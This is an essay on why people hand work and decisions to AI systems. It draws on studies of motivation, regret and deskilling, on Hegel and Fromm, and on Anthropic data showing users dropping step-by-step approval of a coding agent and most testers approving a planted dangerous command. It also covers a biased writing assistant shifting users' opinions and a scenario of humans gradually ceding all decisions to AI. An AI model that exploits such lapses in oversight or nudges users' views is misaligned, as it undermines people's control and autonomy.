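With *n* = 20 and *d* = 0.1, directing gives her twice as much satisfaction as doing the work herself. If the machine is productive enough, delegating can therefore be more satisfying even when it brings only a weak feeling of achievement. But satisfaction may not add up like this, and *d* may be zero. A mountaineer doesn't feel that twenty helicopter rides to a summit are worth one climb, however fast the helicopter is.

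Experiments on writing suggest that *d* depends on how much people contribute. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, and found that people generally didn't feel they owned a text that AI had written for them, though they felt more ownership when they had more influence over it. They still tended not to name the AI as an author. Someone can evidently claim credit for a text without feeling that they own it, which suits a person who wants status better than one who wants to feel competent.

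McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024), in *Establishing the importance of co‑creation and self‑efficacy in creative collaboration*, found that people wrote more creative poems alone than when they edited a poem written by an AI system. In a second experiment, this disadvantage disappeared when people wrote the poem together with the AI. The difference seemed to depend on how confident they felt in their own creativity. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* also warns that giving writers a passive role in early creative work can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and that good writers may lose more than weak ones.

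The most widely reported experiments tested what happens when AI help stops. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did short professional writing tasks, such as a Facebook post or an email. Each person did two tasks in a row (Dataconomy, 2025). Some worked alone both times, while others had AI help with only the first task. The last experiment added groups who had help with only the second task or with both. After each task, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom.

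AI improved people's work on the task they used it for, but they did no better on the next task when they had to work alone. After switching to solo work, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% (Fortune, 2025). In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers suggest that AI can take over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what make it stimulating, and that people notice the contrast when they return to working alone.

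These results, which critics often cite as a warning against AI, may be more useful for explaining why people would keep using it. The participants were bored when they had to write without help, and a bored person is likely to ask for help again. They were also less motivated when they felt more in control, which doesn't fit well with the view that people find work satisfying because they control it. However, we can't learn much about careers from short writing tasks for strangers, and people may get used to working alone again after a day or two.

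Other studies have mixed results on whether working with AI makes people feel more capable. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement at work, through a sense of meaning and confidence in one's creativity. *From humans to AI* describes an earlier study in which people who created something with AI gained no significant creative confidence, unlike people who worked with another human. *Too much, too little, or just right?* reports two experiments on AI services in which well-being, in the sense of meaning and personal growth, was higher when the person and the AI shared the work than when either did most of it. If that pattern holds, *d* might fall as machines take over more of each task, even while *n* rises.

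Programmers who supervise agents are probably the best guide to how this feels over months. Ruanqianqian Huang and colleagues, in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. The developers generally liked working with agents, but they kept control of the design and checked the code carefully, mainly because they cared about the quality of the software. That reason is instrumental, so it should weaken as agents get better.

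Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53. The employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done by anyone, as with the Bun rewrite. One engineer interviewed had thought they loved writing code but found that they mostly loved what came of it. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their job satisfaction. These two engineers would have very different values of *d* for the same tool. Because everyone in the sample works for the company that sells the tool, the sample may include a smaller share of people like the second engineer than the profession does.

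### The master who depends on the servant

Philosophers have a much older argument that people who have everything done for them end up with less than they wanted. It comes from a passage about a master and a servant in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) and goes roughly like this.

1. The master wants to be independent, and wants somebody else to recognise him as such.
2. He tries to get both by making another person serve him.
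3. The servant now does all the work, so the master depends on the servant for everything he enjoys.
4. The master doesn't see the servant as an equal, so the servant's recognition is worth little to him.
5. The servant shapes things through his work and comes to see his own abilities in them.
6. So mastery defeats itself, and the servant develops in a way that the master doesn't.

Mark Coeckelbergh applied this to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). Responding to warnings that robots might enslave people, he argued that the main problem is that people remain masters. Once machines do the work, their owners become vulnerable because they depend on the machines, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world directly. He considered the objection that owners still have to keep the machines running, and answered that repairing a machine counts as work, because the owner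 has to handle it and know how it functions, but monitoring it does not.

That standard seems too strict. It implies that Sumner did little work on most of the 11 days because he mainly monitored his agents. But he spent that time finding out why they went wrong and changing their instructions, which is much closer to repairing a machine than to watching one. Hegel's fifth step could therefore apply to a person who directs machines, as long as the job stays difficult. It applies less well to someone who only approves their proposals.

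Hegel's argument implies that delegation will disappoint people, but not that they will delegate more. Martin Heidegger supplied that step in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), claiming that the will to master technology becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. If people then try to regain control with more technology, they depend on it more each time. Sumner, for example, couldn't check a million lines himself, so he sensibly had other agents check them, but this meant relying on Claude to find Claude's mistakes.

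Heidegger gave no evidence that people usually respond in this way, and sometimes they don't. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and it shut the last one in 2023. Other people respond to a feeling of losing control by looking for a powerful authority to take charge, a response psychologists call compensatory control.

The third step is also open to the objection that people depend on many things without losing command of their lives. A woman with a pacemaker would die without it, but it doesn't interfere with her choice of career or husband. Hegel's servant threatens the master's independence because he has a will of his own and might stop obeying. A pacemaker has no will, and an AI agent falls somewhere in between, since it interprets its orders and often takes the initiative. How much an owner should worry depends on whether she can check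 the agent, whether she can replace it and whose interests it serves, much as in Bandura's account of proxy control.

*GenAI dependence and graduate students' research creativity* distinguishes functional dependence on AI, where students use it as a tool, from a deeper "existential" dependence. Both were associated with better collaboration between student and machine, but the association was stronger for functional dependence. One suggested reason is that functional dependence leaves the student in active control, though the study didn't test this.

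The fourth step is even harder to apply to machines. A company director who wants recognition can get it from other directors, and hardly needs it from his software. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* defends the comparison by pointing to soldiers who name their robots and even risk their own lives to save them. This is good evidence that people become attached to machines, but a soldier can be fond of a robot without caring whether it respects him.

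*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) challenges Hegel's conclusion. On this view, the master's main wrong is that he dominates another person, and whether he fails on his own terms matters less. If that's right, much of the story's force is moral and doesn't carry over to machines, unless they can be wronged too. Coeckelbergh also questions the talk of masters and slaves, but thinks it draws attention to relations between people, such as the power that automation gives to some and the jobs it takes from others. The role of master doesn't fit a clerk whose employer replaces her with software.

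Smith's slaveholders give another reason to doubt that masters will see their mistake and change course. They depended on their slaves for almost everything, and Smith expected them to hold on to their power because they enjoyed it. Mastery may well have harmed them in the ways Hegel describes, but if so, they didn't notice or didn't mind.

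## When do people want to be relieved of decisions?

People also hand over decisions because they dread making them. A man who has to pick a care home for his father may want somebody else to do it, even someone who would choose no better, because he can't bear to be the one who sent him there. Handing over the choice gives him some relief, though no status or free time.

This motive matters because it doesn't depend on machines getting better. With a control premium of 16.7%, a person who is right half the time would hand a decision only to a machine that is right at least about 58% of the time. If the decision also causes her distress, and she would give up 30% of its value to avoid that, her break-even falls to 50 × (1 + 0.167 − 0.3), or about 43%, so she would accept a machine that decides worse than she does. The 30% is illustrative, but any burden larger than her control premium has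 the same effect.

Responsibility for other people seems to add to the burden of making decisions. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others makes us less confident* describes research in which people trusted their judgement less when they were accountable for somebody else, although they judged just as well.

### Parents who wouldn't give up the choice

In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had usually made that decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. The American parents expressed more guilt and anger, and more doubt about whether things could have gone differently. The French parents grieved too, but they seemed more at peace with how it had happened.

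The two countries differ in many other ways, so the interviews can't show that deciding caused the guilt. Botti and colleagues therefore added three laboratory studies in which people imagined the same situation. Those who imagined making the choice themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it.

Yet in a 2010 lecture, Iyengar said that when the American parents were asked whether they wished the doctors had decided, all of them said no. This is good evidence that psychological needs limit delegation, since these parents wanted to keep the decision even though it had caused them pain. But it may also show how much people's wishes depend on local custom. The French parents had grown up with a system in which doctors decide, and they don't seem to have felt deprived of the choice. If machines came to make such decisions routinely, the next generation of parents might not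 feel deprived either.

### Regret and blame

People who dread a choice can put it off, but delegating it gets the choice made and makes someone else responsible for it. Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams studied this motive in *Delegating Decisions* (2018), which concerns choices that people expect to regret. Hüholt and Szech (2026) summarize this and earlier work by Steffel and others in *Trusting machines with morality*. They report that people delegate more when choosing for others, especially between two bad outcomes, and care less about the delegate's expertise than about passing on the responsibility.

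It isn't obvious that a machine can take responsibility from anyone, since nobody can sack it or make it feel ashamed. Hüholt and Szech tested whether people try to pass responsibility to it anyway. The choice was between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Both reduce the risk that a young child dies. The net was the default, and the experimenters actually paid the donation for one participant in ten. Some participants could either decide for themselves or delegate to an AI system, while others could decide or delegate to another participant. They knew nothing about how the AI or the other participant would decide, and anyone who delegated would never learn the result.

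In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. So people were more willing to hand a moral decision to a machine than to a human, although surveys usually find that they don't want machines to make moral decisions at all. Hüholt and Szech think this is because people who judge a hypothetical machine from outside have nothing to gain from it, while people who face a hard choice themselves do have something to gain.

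The comparison is a little unfair to humans, because the human delegate was a stranger with no special knowledge. A doctor or a priest might have done better against the AI.

In the first study, a wish to hand over responsibility came up in 44% of the explanations for delegating to a human, but only 19% of those for delegating to the AI. Since far more people delegated to the AI, these shares amount to about 12 and 13 people. The AI attracted more delegators largely because about 30 people said it would make a better decision, while only one person said this of the human delegate.

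Trust in the machine's ability therefore seems to explain the difference better than the wish to avoid responsibility does, but Hüholt and Szech suspect that the trust is partly an excuse. In the second study, they told some participants that the choice was hypothetical, and asked everyone to rate how well AI makes such decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it wasn't. Among people who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. People seem to have rated AI more highly when doing so helped them justify delegating a real decision to it. The effect is small, though, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

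People who delegate a decision may also hope that others will blame them less. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could pass a logic task to another person or to an artificial agent, and were rewarded or punished for their decision to delegate or not. Hüholt and Szech cite the experiment as evidence that when things go wrong, people who delegated to a machine are punished less than people who delegated to a human. But they also cite earlier work in which observers gave smaller rewards to people who had chosen a machine.

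Delegating a decision can also make other people less cooperative. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which one player lends money and the other decides whether to repay it. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers repaid less often after any delegation, and the drop was larger when an algorithm had decided, because they felt that the lender had made no effort. Customers may therefore feel less obligated to a bank manager who leaves loan decisions to software.

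### Do people hand over losses more readily?

If people delegate to escape regret, they should be more eager to delegate when they could lose something. Three studies reported by Candrian and Scherer (2022) in *Rise of the machines* support this. People preferred delegating to AI rather than to humans, particularly when decisions involved losses. Candrian and Scherer connect this preference with social risk, the risk that comes from depending on another person. Explaining how the delegate reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to humans, but not to AI.

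*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* found that participants strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI one when they earned money for good performance, even if the AI had done better at the task. When they instead lost money for poor performance, they delegated to both at similar rates.

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result and found the reverse. They had 200 students in Wolfsburg do a tedious coding task. Half were paid €5 in banknotes and then faced an investment that might lose them €3. The other half earned €2 and had a chance to win €3 more. Each student had to choose who would handle the investment, a robo-adviser with a 70% chance of success or a human expert with a 60% chance. Everyone therefore ended up with either €2 or €5, and choosing the robo-adviser was worth 30 cents more on average. Of the students who could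 win money, 91% chose the robo-adviser, compared with only 77% of those who could lose it.

Hüholt and Szech also varied the wording. Some participants chose which charity would receive a donation, and others chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The rate of delegation to the AI was 17.7% in the first case and 16.2% in the second, which is no real difference.

| Experiment | Possible delegates | Effect of facing a loss |
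|---|---|---|
| Candrian and Scherer | AI or a human agent | Stronger preference for AI |
| *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance* | AI or a human assistant | Preference for the human disappeared |
| Bizer and colleagues | Robo-adviser or human expert | Fewer people chose the algorithm |
| Hüholt and Szech | AI or another participant | No clear effect |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, and likewise found no significant difference between gains and losses. That result and the one from Karlsruhe are the most relevant here because the students in Wolfsburg couldn't keep the decision, so their answers show which delegate people prefer but not whether they want one.

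These results are too mixed to assume that the prospect of a loss drives people towards machines. But the experiments mostly changed how people saw the same few euros. Losing €3 of one's earnings isn't much like choosing which patient gets the last bed, and people who lose only their own money don't have to answer to anyone else.

### Fromm on the escape from freedom

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm thought that people flee from freedom in general, not only from particular painful choices. In *Escape from Freedom* (1941), written after he had left Nazi Germany, he tried to explain why millions of people had eagerly given up their freedom. He argued that most people in the Middle Ages had a fixed place in society, which limited them but also gave them a sense of who they were. In his account, the Reformation and the growth of markets took away this fixed place. People gained "freedom from" old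 authorities, but many felt alone, insignificant and anxious.

Fromm saw two ways out. A person can go on to "freedom to", expressing himself through love and work that are really his own. If he can't, he will probably try to get rid of his freedom. He may submit to a leader or dominate others, turn to destruction, or become what Fromm called an automaton, who adopts the wishes his society expects of him and believes they are his own. Fromm compared the automaton to a man who carries out a hypnotic suggestion and then invents reasons for having wanted to.

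Of these, Fromm's automaton most resembles a person who relies heavily on AI. Someone who always accepts the film, flat and holiday her software suggests could sincerely believe she chose them all. Devotion to a leader is a poorer comparison, since few people feel devoted to the software they use.

Fromm's history has not held up very well. He believed that Nazism appealed above all to the lower middle class, whom economic change had left especially insecure. Richard Hamilton, in *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982), examined election results from large German cities and found that the Nazis did best in the wealthier districts. Fromm's psychology could still be right, but it loses its main example. It's also hard to test, because Fromm would predict that people insist their wishes are their own even when they aren't.

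Fromm thought people flee from freedom when they lack the chance to develop themselves, and he saw self-actualisation as the cure for the wish to submit. If he was right, people with absorbing work and close ties would hand over fewer decisions, while those whose jobs machines had taken might hand over more. His theory therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about delegation.

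### Looking for an outside authority

Research on compensatory control comes closest to testing Fromm's idea experimentally. According to Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), the theory holds that people want to see the world as orderly because they can feel able to influence events only in an orderly world. People who feel they lack personal control may therefore put more faith in something powerful that seems to keep order.

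Aaron Kay and colleagues introduced this account in *God and the Government* (2008). In their first experiment, participants wrote about a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none. They then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events in the universe. Those who had recalled a lack of control rated this as more likely. The effect was absent when the questions described God as a creator and didn't mention control. In other studies, Kay and colleagues found a similar link between low personal control and support for the political system.

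The first experiment had only about nine people in each group. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and Kay was one of the researchers. Belief in a controlling God averaged 2.55 out of 7 among Dutch participants who recalled lacking control and 2.76 among those who recalled having it. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch results were about five times as likely if recalling a lack of control had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the American results were about 11 times as likely.

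This failure counts against the method more than against the theory. Remembering an uncontrollable event didn't make people feel less in control of their lives, so the experiment never created the feeling that was supposed to strengthen their belief in a controlling God. Many had recalled harmless surprises, such as a neighbour paying for dinner. Americans who felt less in control tended to believe more in a controlling God, but the link was weak, and the Dutch data showed none.

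The wider record is mixed. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a public list of replications, records only this one failed attempt. Hoogeveen and colleagues count seven earlier tests of the effect within larger studies, and report that these tests, though mostly small, supported it on the whole. They also cite a meta-analysis of 55 experiments on how people seek order after a threat to their control. The average correlation was 0.24, which a later reanalysis reduced to about 0.19 after allowing for unpublished failures. Goode, Keefer and Molina, in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, found that a threat to control strengthened Americans' belief that hard work guarantees success. Anderson and Reedy (2019), in *Compensatory Control Theory and Public Opinion on Nuclear Policy*, found only mixed support for the theory in a national survey about nuclear waste storage.

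The outside authorities in these studies were God, governments and a belief in just rewards, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork. A system that keeps the trains and hospitals running might well reassure people who feel that their lives are out of control. But AI can also cause that feeling. Under the theory, we would expect a clerk who fears losing her job to software to turn to the government or her church for protection. Compensatory control could therefore lead people to demand more regulation of AI as easily as to delegate more decisions to it.

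### Citizens who would rather not decide

Voting and following politics take effort, and one person's vote rarely changes the outcome, so citizens have less reason than most decision-makers to want to keep their role. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans don't want a larger part in political decisions. In a 1998 national survey, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action. About three in ten agreed that the government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts, and a similar share said the same of successful business people.

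In their view, these citizens are most upset by the suspicion that politicians serve themselves. They would gladly leave decisions to people who had nothing to gain, as long as they could step in if something went badly wrong. In effect, they want formal authority that they hardly ever have to use. An AI system might seem to suit them because it has no relatives or friends to enrich, but the firm that supplies it may have interests of its own.

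Michael Neblo and colleagues challenged Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010). They asked Americans whether they would take part in discussions of policy, and offered some of them a real online session with their own member of Congress. Far more people were willing than that account would suggest, and those who normally stayed out of party politics were especially interested. So some citizens who say they would leave everything to experts may be rejecting politics as they know it, and might take part if they had a better way to do so.

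Polls about AI politicians face the same difficulty. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI system. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. But the question combined two proposals, and people who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes.

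People may also choose a machine and then like its decisions less. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which 64% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how much each of them earned from a set of tasks, but they were generally happier with the decisions that people made. If citizens react to an AI government the same way, it could become less popular once it starts making decisions.

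Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a political title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, which had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, as the minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said that decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step, and that this would free them from corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority remained with a human.

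Diella's ministerial title is poor evidence of what it decides. It would have real authority if officials routinely accepted its choice of contractor, even if they kept the right to reject it, but very little if they wrote the criteria to suit a favoured bidder and Diella only added up the points. The government didn't explain what human oversight there would be, so it was unclear how much authority Diella would have. Rama's promise was addressed to citizens who distrusted the people making the decisions, much as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would have expected, and had nothing to do with ministers finding their work a burden.

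### What makes people hold on or let go

When given the choice, most people still prefer to decide for themselves. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) found that participants were more willing to delegate to AI than to a human, but attributed much of the remaining reluctance to a general wish to keep decisions, and less to distrust of AI.

People are less keen to make a decision themselves when it is difficult. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, 16.8% of those who found the choice between the donations very easy delegated it, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult. Most people in both groups still made the choice themselves. People rated the difficulty afterwards, so some who delegated may have justified this by calling the choice difficult.

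Higher stakes can make people more or less willing to delegate. In the Zurich experiment on the control premium, people paid about twice as much to keep a decision when the payoffs doubled. When Hüholt and Szech made the donation real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to another person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Perhaps when a decision is serious, people are less willing to leave it to an arbitrary stranger and more willing to leave it to something they can imagine is an expert.

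Whether people want to be relieved of a decision also depends on who will suffer from a mistake and who will have to explain it. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional layoff, in which interviewees' main reason for wanting to delegate to AI was to relieve themselves of the responsibility. The people affected by the decision often preferred a human to make it. Managers could therefore hand over the decisions that their employees most want a person to make.

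It is less clear whether conflict makes people want to give up decisions. Many citizens seem to want to leave politics to others because they dislike the arguments, but the quarrelling teams in Cologne demanded more than the harmonious ones before they would give a decision away. A team member who gives up a decision may feel that she has lost to her partner, which isn't a concern for a citizen who stops following politics. People who enjoy making a decision, as a keen cook enjoys planning a dinner, have no burden to be relieved of.

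### Relief with a way back

People who delegate to save effort lose little by keeping the right to take the decision back, and they seem to value that right. In an experiment on buying shares, reported by the AI research website AIhub, participants were more likely to accept an algorithm if they knew they would see its choices before it invested the money than if they had to trust those choices without seeing them first.

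People who want to avoid blame get much less relief from handing over a decision if they can still overrule it. Suppose software picks a care home for a man's father and gives the man a week to object. If his father is miserable there, the man will know that he could have stopped it. So the wish to avoid blame, unlike the wish for convenience, gives people a reason to give up formal authority as well as real authority.

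The American parents wanted to keep even the right that made them feel guilty, so people don't always act on this reason. Hüholt and Szech's participants couldn't take the decision back once they had delegated it, so we don't know how many would have wanted to take it back. An easy way to find out would be to repeat the experiment and let delegators keep a veto at no charge if they wanted one. Those who declined it would presumably be looking for relief from responsibility.

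A veto may also go unused for the same reason. A caseworker who follows the software's recommendation and is wrong can blame the software, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the blame is entirely hers. Unless her employer protects her from that blame, she has a good reason to follow the recommendation even when she doubts it.

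## Does the wish to decide survive long reliance on machines?

The argument that psychological needs restrain delegation assumes that the wish to decide lasts. A caseworker who follows her software's recommendations for twenty years to avoid blame may end up unable to judge a case herself, and she may no longer want to. Experiments that measured how much people would pay to decide for themselves don't show whether the wish survives such long reliance, because they took a few hours at most and their participants had been making their own decisions all their lives.

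### How reliance could feed on itself

The worry is that delegation sets off a loop.

1. A person hands some decisions to a machine, perhaps only because she is busy.
2. She gets less practice at making them.
3. Her skill falls.
4. The machine's advantage over her grows, even if the machine stays the same.
5. Keeping a decision now costs her more, so she hands over others.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, finds a loop of this kind in the Theory of Technology Dominance, which the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton developed. A firm adopts a technology because it is efficient, its workers lose skills, and so they rely on the technology more.

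Under the break-even rule for the control premium, a person can come to prefer a machine that hasn't improved, because her own skill has declined. Suppose an investor picks well 70% of the time and her software picks well 75% of the time. With a premium of 16.7%, she wants software that is right about 82% of the time (70 × 1.167), so she keeps the decision. Then she has a baby and lets the software choose for two years. Her own success rate falls to 60% and her break-even to 70%, so she now prefers the software. Deciding for herself would lower her success rate by 15 percentage points, up from five before the break. She would keep using the software even if its success rate fell to 72%.

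Something outside the loop had to start it, in her case a lack of time. In a firm it might be competition.

The investor can act only on the success rate she believes she has. If we call that *c*, and her premium *p*, her break-even is *c*(1 + *p*). Her real skill affects what she does only if she notices that it has changed. If she loses confidence, *c* falls and she delegates more, even if she is as good as ever. She also delegates more if she loses the wish to decide, because *p* falls. An observer who sees her delegate more can't tell which has happened. Most studies of long reliance measure skill, some measure confidence, and hardly any measure the wish to decide.

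### Pilots, drivers and doctors

Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, although many said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If this is typical, the parts of a skill closest to deciding may fade fastest. But the researchers had no earlier results for the same pilots, so some of them may never have been much better.

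Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers for *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020). Those who had used GPS more were worse at finding their way through a virtual environment without it. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, a very small group, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. The heavy users hadn't started out with a lower opinion of their sense of direction, which makes it less likely that they used GPS more because they were already bad navigators.

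In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that gave doctors an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These were experienced doctors, so a fall that large within months would be alarming if the AI caused it. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones.

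Machines can also stop people from learning a skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower in the exam, where nobody had help. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

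There is fairly good evidence that relying on machines can lower people's skills, and some of that evidence concerns judgement. How much this matters depends on the skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't count a navigator as disempowered if she can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on what she values. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly see little harm in a programmer forgetting how to write code alone if he and AI together produce better code than before.

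They worry more about the loss of judgement, since people need judgement to supervise the machine. A radiographer who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows the image will be useless. AI systems mostly give no such sign before they fail, so users have to rely on their own expertise to catch errors, and they can't do that if their expertise has faded.

### People who don't notice

Buijsman and colleagues distinguish losing skill from what they call metacognitive deskilling, where people trust their unaided judgement less. They cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on decision aids. In the break-even rule, this lowers *c*, so the doctors will hand over more decisions than their skill justifies.

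In other studies people lose skill, or use less of it, without losing confidence. Bastani's students who did worse in the exam didn't think they had learned less. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 2026) reports something similar from three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Many could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it often misled them.

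Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done changed the results but didn't eliminate the pattern. The name overstates what the experiments measured. Someone who doesn't check the answer to a puzzle may still care a lot about choosing her own career, and a single session can't show that the wish to decide has weakened over time.

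But the false confidence is a problem for the restraining argument, which depends on people noticing what they lose. If the investor thinks of the software's good picks as her own, she won't feel that she has stopped deciding. She might sincerely tell a researcher that she values making her own choices.

People can also adopt a machine's opinions without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts tended to favour that side too, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the assistant's bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it contradicted it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that altered values are harder to repair than lost skills, partly because the person who would have to notice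 the change now holds the new values. The wish to decide is itself a value, so in principle it could change in the same way, for instance if an assistant always treated deciding as a chore, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What experienced users do

The best evidence on how people behave over many months comes from the companies that sell AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asked for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

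Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users stopped it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, a turn being the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

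The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. In 7% of cases users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program, and in another 7% they had received enough help to carry on alone. So most interruptions are attempts to get a better result, which fits with Anthropic's staff stepping in less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3.

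These figures are poor evidence that anyone's wish to decide has weakened. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed. Some new users may also have wanted fewer approvals from the start but not yet found the setting.

Later data from the same product suggest that people stop exercising some kinds of control long before others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to go on caring about what the agent sets out to do after they have lost interest in how it does it, though they may reject more plans just because plans are worse than single commands.

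Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a loss of attention within a single session, and the testers had no code of their own to protect. The company also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was making automated review the default for most of its individual and team customers. Later figures will be harder to interpret because turning approvals off used to be evidence of what people wanted, whereas someone who never approves anything now may just not have opened the settings.

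Programmers mostly make decisions about code. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs that users were handing over judgements of value. Severe cases of each type were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk that the user would end up with distorted beliefs, or with judgements or actions that weren't really their own. People asked for complete scripts of what to say to a partner and accepted them word for word. One group of heavily dependent users asked about things as small as whether to shower or eat first.

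Some people who sent messages that Claude drafted regretted it afterwards and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had delegated very personal decisions and still wished they had made them themselves. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values. The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

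Other users seem to have been content. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed as well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If that's right, some of these people never had much of a wish to decide, so they aren't losing one. We can't tell from a week of separate conversations, because a person who asks a chatbot whether to shower first may have asked her sister the same thing ten years ago.

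### A conservatorship for everyone

Krook expects the loop to continue even if AI systems are perfectly loyal. He assumes that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people will hand over decisions until it is "illogical" to keep any, since they would only do worse. He compares the result to a conservatorship, an American legal arrangement in which a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of somebody who can't manage them. Institutions would then start to resist human decisions, making the arrangement hard to leave.

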